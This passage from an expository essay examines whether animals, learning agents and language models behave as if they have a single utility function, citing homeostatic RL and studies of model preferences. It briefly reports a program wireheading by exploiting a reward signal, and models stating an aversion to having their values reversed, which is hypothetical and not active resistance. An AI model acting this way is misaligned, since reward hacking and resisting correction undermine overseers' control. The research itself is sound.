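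The model is limited because each Vᵢ predicts what will happen if the animal keeps behaving as it did while learning. If a new need calls for quite different behaviour, the weighted sum may be misleading. An animal that can plan ahead could avoid this problem, and some researchers think planning explains the rats' behaviour. Millidge and colleagues reply that even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to their needs, so the mechanism is probably simpler than planning.

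Many neuroscientists think dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. In the standard theory, this signal is about reward in general. If the Reward Bases model is right, individual neurons should respond more to some kinds of reward than to others. Millidge and colleagues tested this by reanalysing recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from a monkey that saw signs for different amounts of juice and banana. The neurons' activity reflected the kind of reward as well as its general value. Some neurons responded most to signs for food and others to signs for drink. The researchers call this a preliminary test because all the data came from one animal.

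*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) cites two later findings that suggest the same conclusion: different dopamine neurons signal errors about different features of a reward, and several independent pathways carry information about the body's needs to the dopamine system.

The Reward Bases model puts all the options on one scale at any moment, but the scale changes with the animal's needs. If the weights never changed, the model would give the same values as an ordinary single-reward model. The model suggests how an animal could have many lasting wants and still act at each moment like an agent with one utility function.

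Walasek and Brown doubt that people can always form such a sum. They imagine a university choosing between one candidate with a research score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and another with 40 and 7. They argue that nothing determines whether 22 points of research outweigh 3 points of teaching. The university can decide by research alone, by teaching alone, or by counting how many criteria each candidate wins on. With three or more candidates and criteria, counting can lead to circular preferences, for the same reason that majority voting can on a company board. They admit that it is hard to prove that a common scale doesn't exist. One way to test their view would be to look at many appointments, since a university that always traded research for teaching at the same rate would be behaving as if it had a common scale.

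### Turning needs into a reward

Homeostatic reinforcement learning derives an agent's rewards from the body's needs, whereas most models of reinforcement learning don't explain where rewards come from. Homeostasis is the process that keeps conditions such as body temperature and water content close to the levels the body needs. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed.

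Let hᵢ be the current level of need i and hᵢ* its ideal level, or set point. The agent's total drive is

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where H stands for all the current levels together, and n and m control how much large shortages count. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose n = 4 and m = 2, and an animal is 3 units short of food and 1 unit short of water. Its drive is √(3⁴ + 1⁴) = √82, or about 9.06. Eating one unit of food reduces this to √(2⁴ + 1⁴) = √17, or about 4.12, so the reward is 4.93. Drinking one unit of water instead reduces it only to 9, for a reward of 0.06. If the animal already had enough food, eating another unit would increase its drive and the reward would be negative.

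One need can also make satisfying another less rewarding. If the same animal were 3 units short of water instead of 1, eating a unit of food would reduce its drive from 12.73 to 9.85, for a reward of only 2.88. Yoshida and colleagues say experimenters have observed this kind of competition between needs in animals.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximising these rewards amounts to keeping the drive as low as possible over time, as long as the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose the drive can fall from 5 to 4 and then to 0, or from 5 to 1 and then to 0. Without discounting, both routes earn a total of 5. If the second reward counts for half, the first route earns 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 and the second earns 4 + ½ × 1 = 4.5, so the agent prefers the second route, which reduces the drive more at the first step.

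This kind of agent can also prepare for needs it doesn't have yet. In one simulation, a bell rang before the surroundings turned cold. The simulated animal learned to shiver when it heard the bell. Shivering briefly made it too warm but kept its temperature closer to the set point overall.

As Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge, the formula shows that an animal can have several needs and still have a single reward. They think a better objection is that many needs have limits that an animal must not cross. An animal may want as much food as it can gather while keeping the risk of death below a certain level. Its preferences can then violate the independence axiom, like those of the company that wants its taxis to be fast but safe enough, and no single reward can represent them. But this depends on the limit being absolute. If the animal would accept slightly more risk for much more food, a single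 reward might describe its preferences.

Homeostatic rewards are modelled on needs that an animal can satisfy, but they may not stop an agent from pursuing one of them to extremes. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports that an ordinary learning program exploited a homeostatic reward signal even though the total reward it could earn was provably limited. The program learned to trigger the signal by a shortcut, which researchers call wireheading.

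### One network or four

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested whether an agent does better with one combined reward or with a separate learner for each need. Their simulated agents moved around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. An agent could see the nine squares around it and its internal level of each resource. These levels started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. The agent could raise a level only by moving to squares with that resource.

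One kind of agent had a single neural network that learned from the combined reward, computed using the drive formula with n = 4 and m = 2. The modular agent had four smaller networks, which each received the same information but were rewarded for only one need. Each kind of agent had about 1.09 million adjustable weights in total and learned over 30,000 steps.

The modular agent chose its actions by adding up the values from its four networks. Suppose it had only two, and the food network gave north a value of 3, east 2 and west 0, while the water network gave them 0, 2 and 3. The totals would be 3, 4 and 3, so the agent would go east, although neither network gave east its highest value.

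Learning agents usually need to try some actions at random, or they may settle too early for a poor strategy. Dulberg and colleagues started with agents that acted entirely at random, then reduced random actions to 1 per cent over a period that they varied from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single network did better when this period was longer. Even with a period of one step, the modular agent did at least as well as the best single networks. The researchers think the modular agent requires little random action because its different needs take turns to control it. When it goes to a new part of the grid for food, the water network also learns about that area.

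In another test, halfway through training, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. This disrupted the single network's control of the other three needs, which did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept those needs stable. A later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compared the two designs in various environments. Modular agents coped better when conditions changed and as the number of needs increased.

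### Would separate needs help a real animal?

These are early results from a very simple world. In the 2022 experiments, resources never ran out, all four needs had the same set point, and raising one internal level had no effect on the others. A real animal uses up the food in one place and may have to risk its safety to reach more.

The test with the fixed level may also have been harder for the single network because of how the researchers combined its rewards. A level of 20 is 15 units above the set point. If another need is one unit short, the total drive is √(15⁴ + 1⁴), or about 225.002, and correcting the shortage reduces it to 225, which gives a reward of only 0.002. In the modular agent, the network for that need still receives a reward of 1. The single network may therefore have struggled because its reward was so small rather than because it was a single network. Researchers could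 separate these explanations by training one network on the plain sum of the four separate rewards.

Adding up values can also lead an agent to choose badly. Suppose an agent can go left for food, go right for water, or wait and choose again at the next step. Food and water are each worth 1, the agent can have only one of them, and a reward one step later is worth 0.9 as much. The food network gives left a value of 1, right 0 and waiting 0.9, which is correct only if the agent goes left at the next step. The water network gives left 0, right 1 and waiting 0.9, which is correct only if the agent goes right at the next step. The totals are 1 for left, 1 for right and 1.8 for waiting, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing.

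In Dulberg's simulations, each step of delay halved a reward's value, which makes this problem less likely. The researchers chose that discount because it worked best for the single network, but it may have helped the modular agent too. They suggest that combining the values in a more sophisticated way, such as by having another learning agent adjust the weight of each need, might work better than adding them up.

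They also judged both agents by a single number, the average distance of all the needs from their set points, and the agent that did not learn from a combined reward did better. Similarly, the sorting machine's engineers use a utility function to compare programs, but the best program may not contain one. The agents' results are evidence that an agent with several objectives can do better by a single standard of success, but not that it would do better by every standard.

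*Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* (Merel, Botvinick and Wayne, 2019) describes a related practice in robotics and simulation, where engineers sometimes train parts of a system on separate objectives because these give clearer feedback than the overall task. Hamidi and Deacon cite Dulberg's work as support for keeping objectives separate, but their argument is mainly conceptual, and nobody seems to have independently repeated Dulberg's comparison in 2025 or 2026. A more convincing test would put both designs in a richer world where resources run out and needs affect each other, and give the single network an equally good reward to learn from.

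## Measurements of preferences and goals in language models

A language model learns to continue text, and its developers usually train it further to answer as an assistant. Researchers can ask it to choose between any two outcomes they can describe, and can repeat the question thousands of times without satiety or fatigue affecting its choices. This lets them look for a utility function that covers many more kinds of outcomes than juice or money. Models also come in many sizes, so researchers can test whether choices become more consistent as capability grows.

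### A ranking of 500 outcomes

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They tested 18 open models, from families such as Llama and Qwen, and five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

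A model may answer the same question differently each time, so they usually asked it ten times. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so they concentrated on outcomes that seemed close in utility and that they had seldom compared. They then fitted utilities that vary from one question to the next. Each outcome's utility follows a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ², which gives

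P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are ½, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent of the time.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, and the largest produced them in less than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible results of three pairwise choices are cycles.

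To test whether models' preferences follow expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries among the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If $100 has a utility of 1.2 and nothing has a utility of −0.4, the lottery should have a utility of 0.4, the average of the two. The gap between this average and the lottery's fitted utility shrank as models became more capable. It also shrank with capability when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be the average of the utilities of each possible Democratic winner, weighted by their chances.

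This is the most direct evidence so far that agents come closer to the axioms as they become more capable. But people and monkeys break the independence axiom in particular pairs of gambles, and a small average gap across many lotteries could hide such violations. The larger models also scored higher on exams, so some of the improvement may come from better reading comprehension.

The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues counted a model's preferences as more complete if it chose more decisively, but a forced choice hides preferential gaps. When GPT-4o compared $3,000 with a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money when the amount rose to $10,000, and the car when it fell to $1,000. The researchers infer that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference, so they average the answers over both orders and record a 50–50 split. Averaging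 made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices, but an agent with a gap between $3,000 and the car could give the same answers. To tell a gap from indifference, we would need to know whether the model consistently takes the money when the amount rises slightly, to $3,050.

### What the utilities describe

The fitted utilities include preferences that no developer probably intended. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked outright. Larger models also had utilities more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute this to overlap in the models' training text. If they are right, the method partly measures a ranking that the models learned from the same sources.

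The researchers could also predict an outcome's utility from activity inside the larger models, which they take as evidence that these models represent utilities. Hayden and Niv's warning about neurons applies here too, since anything that influences a choice will correlate with a utility inferred from that choice.

Another test measured whether models prefer to keep their current preferences. The researchers took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked and described futures in which its preference was reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. This resembles Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill. But the models only stated preferences about hypothetical futures, and Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

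The results on delayed rewards are evidence against a fixed goal. The models chose between $1,000 now and some other amount after a delay of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which also describes how people tend to value delayed rewards, and larger models fitted such curves better. Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of any sum by 1 + n if it arrives in n months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 next month, since the later sum is worth only $750 to it. But it prefers $1,500 in eleven months to $1,000 in ten, since these are worth $125 and about $91. After ten months, it will face the first choice and switch to the $1,000. A utility function can describe this agent at any one time, but its earlier and later selves will disagree about what it should do. A chatbot doesn't live through those ten months, so its answers may just imitate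 human ones.

### Choosing investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models the narrower task of choosing between investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. One option might offer an expected return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and the other 12 per cent with 20 per cent.

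In an open model, researchers can read how strongly the model favours each answer. Before it writes anything, it gives a score u to every word or piece of a word that could come next, and it picks option i with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where the sum runs over everything it could write and τ, called the temperature, controls how random the choice is. If A scores 2, B scores 1 and nothing else has a real chance, the model picks A 73 per cent of the time at τ = 1 and 88 per cent at τ = ½. Buchanan and Foster prove that this is equivalent to adding a certain kind of random noise to each score and picking the highest. The equivalence holds for anything a language model writes, so by itself it is as trivial as the twitching robot's utility function. The scores are informative only if they stay the same when the investments do.

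The models' choices were transitive or very nearly transitive, changed smoothly with risk and return, and favoured options with more return and less risk. All twelve models avoided risk, some more than others. Suppose a model scores an investment by subtracting λ times the square of its standard deviation from its return. The safer investment has a return of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, and the riskier one has a return of 12 and a standard deviation of 20. At λ = 0.02, the safer investment scores 5 − 2 = 3 and the riskier one scores 12 − 8 = 4, so the model takes the riskier one. At λ = 0.03, they score 2 and 0, so it takes the safer one.

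The scores also changed for irrelevant reasons. Moving an option within the list could change its score, and adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The order of preference usually stayed the same, so these changes mattered only when two options were almost equally good.

These results are more orderly than those from most human experiments, but the task is also easier. Each investment consists of two numbers, and a model that combines them by any fixed formula will never produce a cycle. Buchanan and Foster also retrained an open model to show different degrees of caution, and its choices closely matched the degrees they specified. A stable utility function is therefore not evidence that a model's preferences would persist through further training.

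### One ranking or several?

A ranking can describe what a model chooses most of the time and still get the probabilities wrong. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such failures in seven open models. In each of four tasks, the models compared every pair from a set of 50 items. They judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life.

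Suppose each item has a fixed score, and the same kind of random noise affects every item. The larger the difference between two scores, the more reliably the model chooses the higher one. If x scores above y and y above z, the difference between x and z is at least as large as either of the smaller differences. The model should therefore choose x over z at least as reliably as it makes the other two choices. This condition is strong stochastic transitivity. In symbols, if P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least ½, then

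P(x, z) ≥ max(P(x, y), P(y, z)).

If a model chooses x over y 70 per cent of the time and y over z 80 per cent of the time, strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose x over z at least 80 per cent of the time. A model that does so only 60 per cent of the time falls short by max(0.7, 0.8) − 0.6 = 0.2. Chawla and colleagues averaged these shortfalls over sets of three items, counting zero wherever the condition held, and compared the average with the one that a single ranking plus noise would produce.

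The imaginary model has no cycle, because its majority choices rank x first, y second and z last. Models can therefore have very few cycles, as Mazeika's largest ones did, and still fail this test. It also passes the test that Regenwetter and colleagues applied to people, since 0.7 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.9. We can reproduce its choices exactly by mixing four rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Share of the time |
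|---|---|
| x, y, z | 50% |
| y, z, x | 20% |
| z, x, y | 20% |
| y, x, z | 10% |

In nearly every combination of model and task, the real models' shortfalls were larger than a single ranking with equal noise could explain. The inconsistencies remained within a single wording and order of presentation. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

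Chawla and colleagues present this as evidence against any single ranking with noise, including the kind Mazeika and colleagues fitted. But Mazeika's method lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others, and that alone can produce a shortfall. Suppose someone always values £101 slightly more than £100, while the appeal of a weekend trip varies with her mood. She might choose the trip over either sum 70 per cent of the time, and £101 over £100 in 99 per cent of cases. The shortfall is 0.29, although on average she ranks the trip first, £101 second and £100 last.

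Unequal noise can't explain some patterns of choice. With independent bell curves like Mazeika's, P(x, z) can't be lower than both P(x, y) and P(y, z). The imaginary model's 60 per cent is lower than both 70 and 80 per cent, so no version of Mazeika's formula fits it or the cycle over whom to sacrifice. Counting violations of this weaker condition would be a fairer test of one ranking against several.

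Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each model's choices, allowing for some random answers. They held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices in them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single ranking, and it improved predictions most for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. The number of rankings varied without an obvious pattern. Gemma 4 31B's choices needed only one for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's needed almost five for the moral dilemmas. Many people's pooled answers to those dilemmas needed between two and three.

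The factual tasks make these results harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in some of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. This discrepancy presumably came from confusion about Denver, so a mixture of rankings need not come from conflicting values. A model with accurate population figures for every city would make choices that contained no cycles and fit a utility function perfectly, but this would not show that it preferred cities to be large. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist, and that noise shared between comparisons could look like a mixture.

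### Moral rankings and the effect of averaging

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or sanctity, and asked which violation was worse. The stories came in six levels of severity and each pair appeared in both orders, which made 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model.

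| Standard | Sets that met it (of 60) |
|---|---|
| For every pair, at least half the choices follow one ranking | 36 |
| For every pair, at least nine tenths of the choices follow one ranking | 8 |
| The choices could come from a mixture of rankings | 13 |

GPT-5.2 did best. It met the half standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the nine-tenths standard in 6.

More sets fitted one ranking than a mixture of several because the half standard depends only on which option the model chooses more often. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. It clearly ranks A first, B second and C third, yet no mixture of rankings gives those probabilities. Nearly all the students in Regenwetter's experiment passed the mixture test, whereas these models usually failed it. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because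 researchers can only estimate a person's probabilities and may attribute a small violation to chance.

Wasson and colleagues found little sign of the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues describe, but the two studies used different tasks and tests. Chawla and colleagues tested whether several rankings predict a model's choices better than one does, which can be true even if no mixture of rankings fits those choices exactly. Wasson and colleagues tested whether a mixture could have produced the choices at all. The rankings that Chawla and colleagues found may also partly reflect differences between prompts.

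The order of the two stories had a large effect, though it is morally irrelevant. Reversing it changed either the ranking or how the choices failed to form one in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of the sets for the model Grok, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad.

Much of this disorder disappeared when the researchers averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets. Four of the five models then had a single ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. All four also passed the mixture test, although Gemini had not passed it in any of its separate sets.

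A small example shows how averaging can create a ranking:

| | x over y | y over z | x over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Opposite order | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 55% |

In the first order, the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the opposite order, all three preferences reverse. On average, the model ranks x above y and y above z, although it doesn't have this ranking in either order.

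Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders, so part of the consistency they report could have the same origin. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because GPT-4o and a smaller version of it gave similar rankings across seven languages and many changes of wording. Wasson and colleagues read each answer before the model had done any reasoning. A model that reasons first might be more consistent, as people tend to be when they can revise their choices.

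### Do models work for what they choose?

A model can say which of two outcomes it prefers without giving anything up. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would also work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. These utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting.

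The same models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In each pair of entries, one was written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking and the other for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

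The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models did have room to improve. When the prompt urged them to do well, their entries won 76.8 per cent of the time against entries written without the encouragement. The models were also affected by what the sponsor would fund. When success would fund something harmful, their entries beat those written with no named cause only 40.5 per cent of the time.

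The result doesn't prove that the models have no preferences, because a conscientious translator who prefers one charity to another might still translate equally well for both. An agent that maximised the fitted utilities might also do its best in both cases, because most of the outcomes involved saving lives and even a low-ranked one might be worth the effort. But Zhou and Ackerman found that promising a preferred outcome did not improve the writing compared with promising nothing. A maximiser that wanted the outcome would have written better if it could. The fitted utilities therefore do not seem to determine how hard these models work.

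The preferences measured in language models may also govern their other behaviour. When the largest models in Mazeika's experiment could answer freely, for instance about which painting to save from a burning museum, they named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time, though they were still judging which outcome was best. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

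### Estimating what someone else wants

Other research tests models' judgements of what a user prefers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for various flights, flats and hotel rooms. If a model says the person would pay $200 for one room and $150 for another, it should also say that the second would have to be $50 cheaper than the first for the person to be indifferent between them. The models' answers to the two kinds of question disagreed by large amounts, and no single utility function fitted them.

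This is a serious problem for software that shops on someone's behalf, but it isn't evidence about the model's own preferences, because someone with stable preferences may still be bad at guessing how much another person would pay for a hotel.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

We can also look for goals in the way systems fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a capable system that does something unintended is likely to do the same wrong thing every time or something different on each attempt. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the average error into two parts:

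error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. If the correct answer is 100 and a system answers 108 and then 112, its average is 110. The squared bias is 100 and the variance is 4, which add up to a mean squared error of 104. If it answers 90 and then 110, the bias is 0 and the whole error of 100 is variance.

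Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, each summed over all the questions in a test. It is about 0.04 for the system that answered 108 and 112, and 1 for the one that answered 90 and 110. Multiple-choice questions need a different formula based on the same idea.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, though they did not test every model on every task. All these models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for more recent systems.

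Error-incoherence increased as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this on its own, so Hägele and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were almost as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

Reasoning for longer doesn't necessarily cause the inconsistency, since a model that is unsure may both think longer and settle on different answers. Allowing the models more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Combining attempts reduced it much more. If the squared bias and the variance are both 0.2, averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to 0.02, and error-incoherence falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. But an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

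### Do larger models fail less consistently?

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions, but their errors were equally or less consistent on the hardest questions, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 models were an exception on the hardest questions.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster with size, meaning that the networks improved faster at finding the right direction than at following it consistently.

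Error-incoherence can rise as performance improves. Suppose a system passes a certain test in the programming tasks with probability p. Its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p. A system that always fails the test therefore has an error-incoherence of 0, while one that passes nine times out of ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9. The measure describes the errors that remain, not how erratic the system is overall. The Qwen3 models improved fastest on the hardest questions, so their errors may have been less consistent partly because they had begun to get some questions right part of the time.

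The paper also reports a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, about a much wider range of agents. Four people listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known humans, and institutions. Five other people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, based partly on how well a single fixed utility function would explain each entity's behaviour. None of them knew the hypothesis. On the whole, the entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent. This held separately for living creatures, AI models and organisations.

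The result fits Stanovich's view that more complex minds have more ways to be inconsistent. But it is based on 11 people's impressions, not on measurements of behaviour. We know about the quarrels and regrets of famous people but almost nothing about a beetle's life, so a beetle's behaviour may look coherent only because we see so little of it. The raters may also have found it easier to imagine a single goal for a simple creature, even one that only follows a few rules, as the blue-shooting robot does.

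### Why inconsistent errors need not mean inconsistent goals

A student who wants to pass an exam may guess on the questions she can't answer. If she took the exam again, many of her wrong answers would be different, so her error-incoherence would be high even though her goal was the same both times.

Consistent results don't establish a consistent goal either. A pupil who works for praise on Monday, for money on Tuesday and out of curiosity on Wednesday may give the same correct answers every day. The change in his motives would affect his behaviour only in a situation where they called for different actions, and exams seldom create such situations.

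The questions about AI safety come closer to testing goals. When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. This suggests it had no settled view, or at least none that determined its answer. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set.

They conclude that advanced systems that fail at complex tasks will probably fail inconsistently, in ways that serve no stable goal. One reason they give is that almost no possible systems whose state changes step by step optimise a fixed objective, so developers would find it hard to make a model that does. But almost no possible computer programs multiply numbers correctly either, and programmers easily write ones that do. How rare optimisers are among all possible systems matters less than what training selects for.

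The study's tasks also gave models little chance to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Hägele and colleagues say the intended objectives of their tasks were well specified. They worry that if developers trained a system on a badly specified objective, bias would come to dominate its errors as it grew more capable. Their conclusion would be weakened if a large group of AI agents worked together at length towards an aim nobody had intended, but exam questions could not have revealed such behaviour.

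To distinguish inconsistent goals from unreliable performance, researchers would have to let a system act freely and observe what it brings about when its first attempts fail. An agent that tries ten different methods may vary widely at every step and still pursue the same goal each time.
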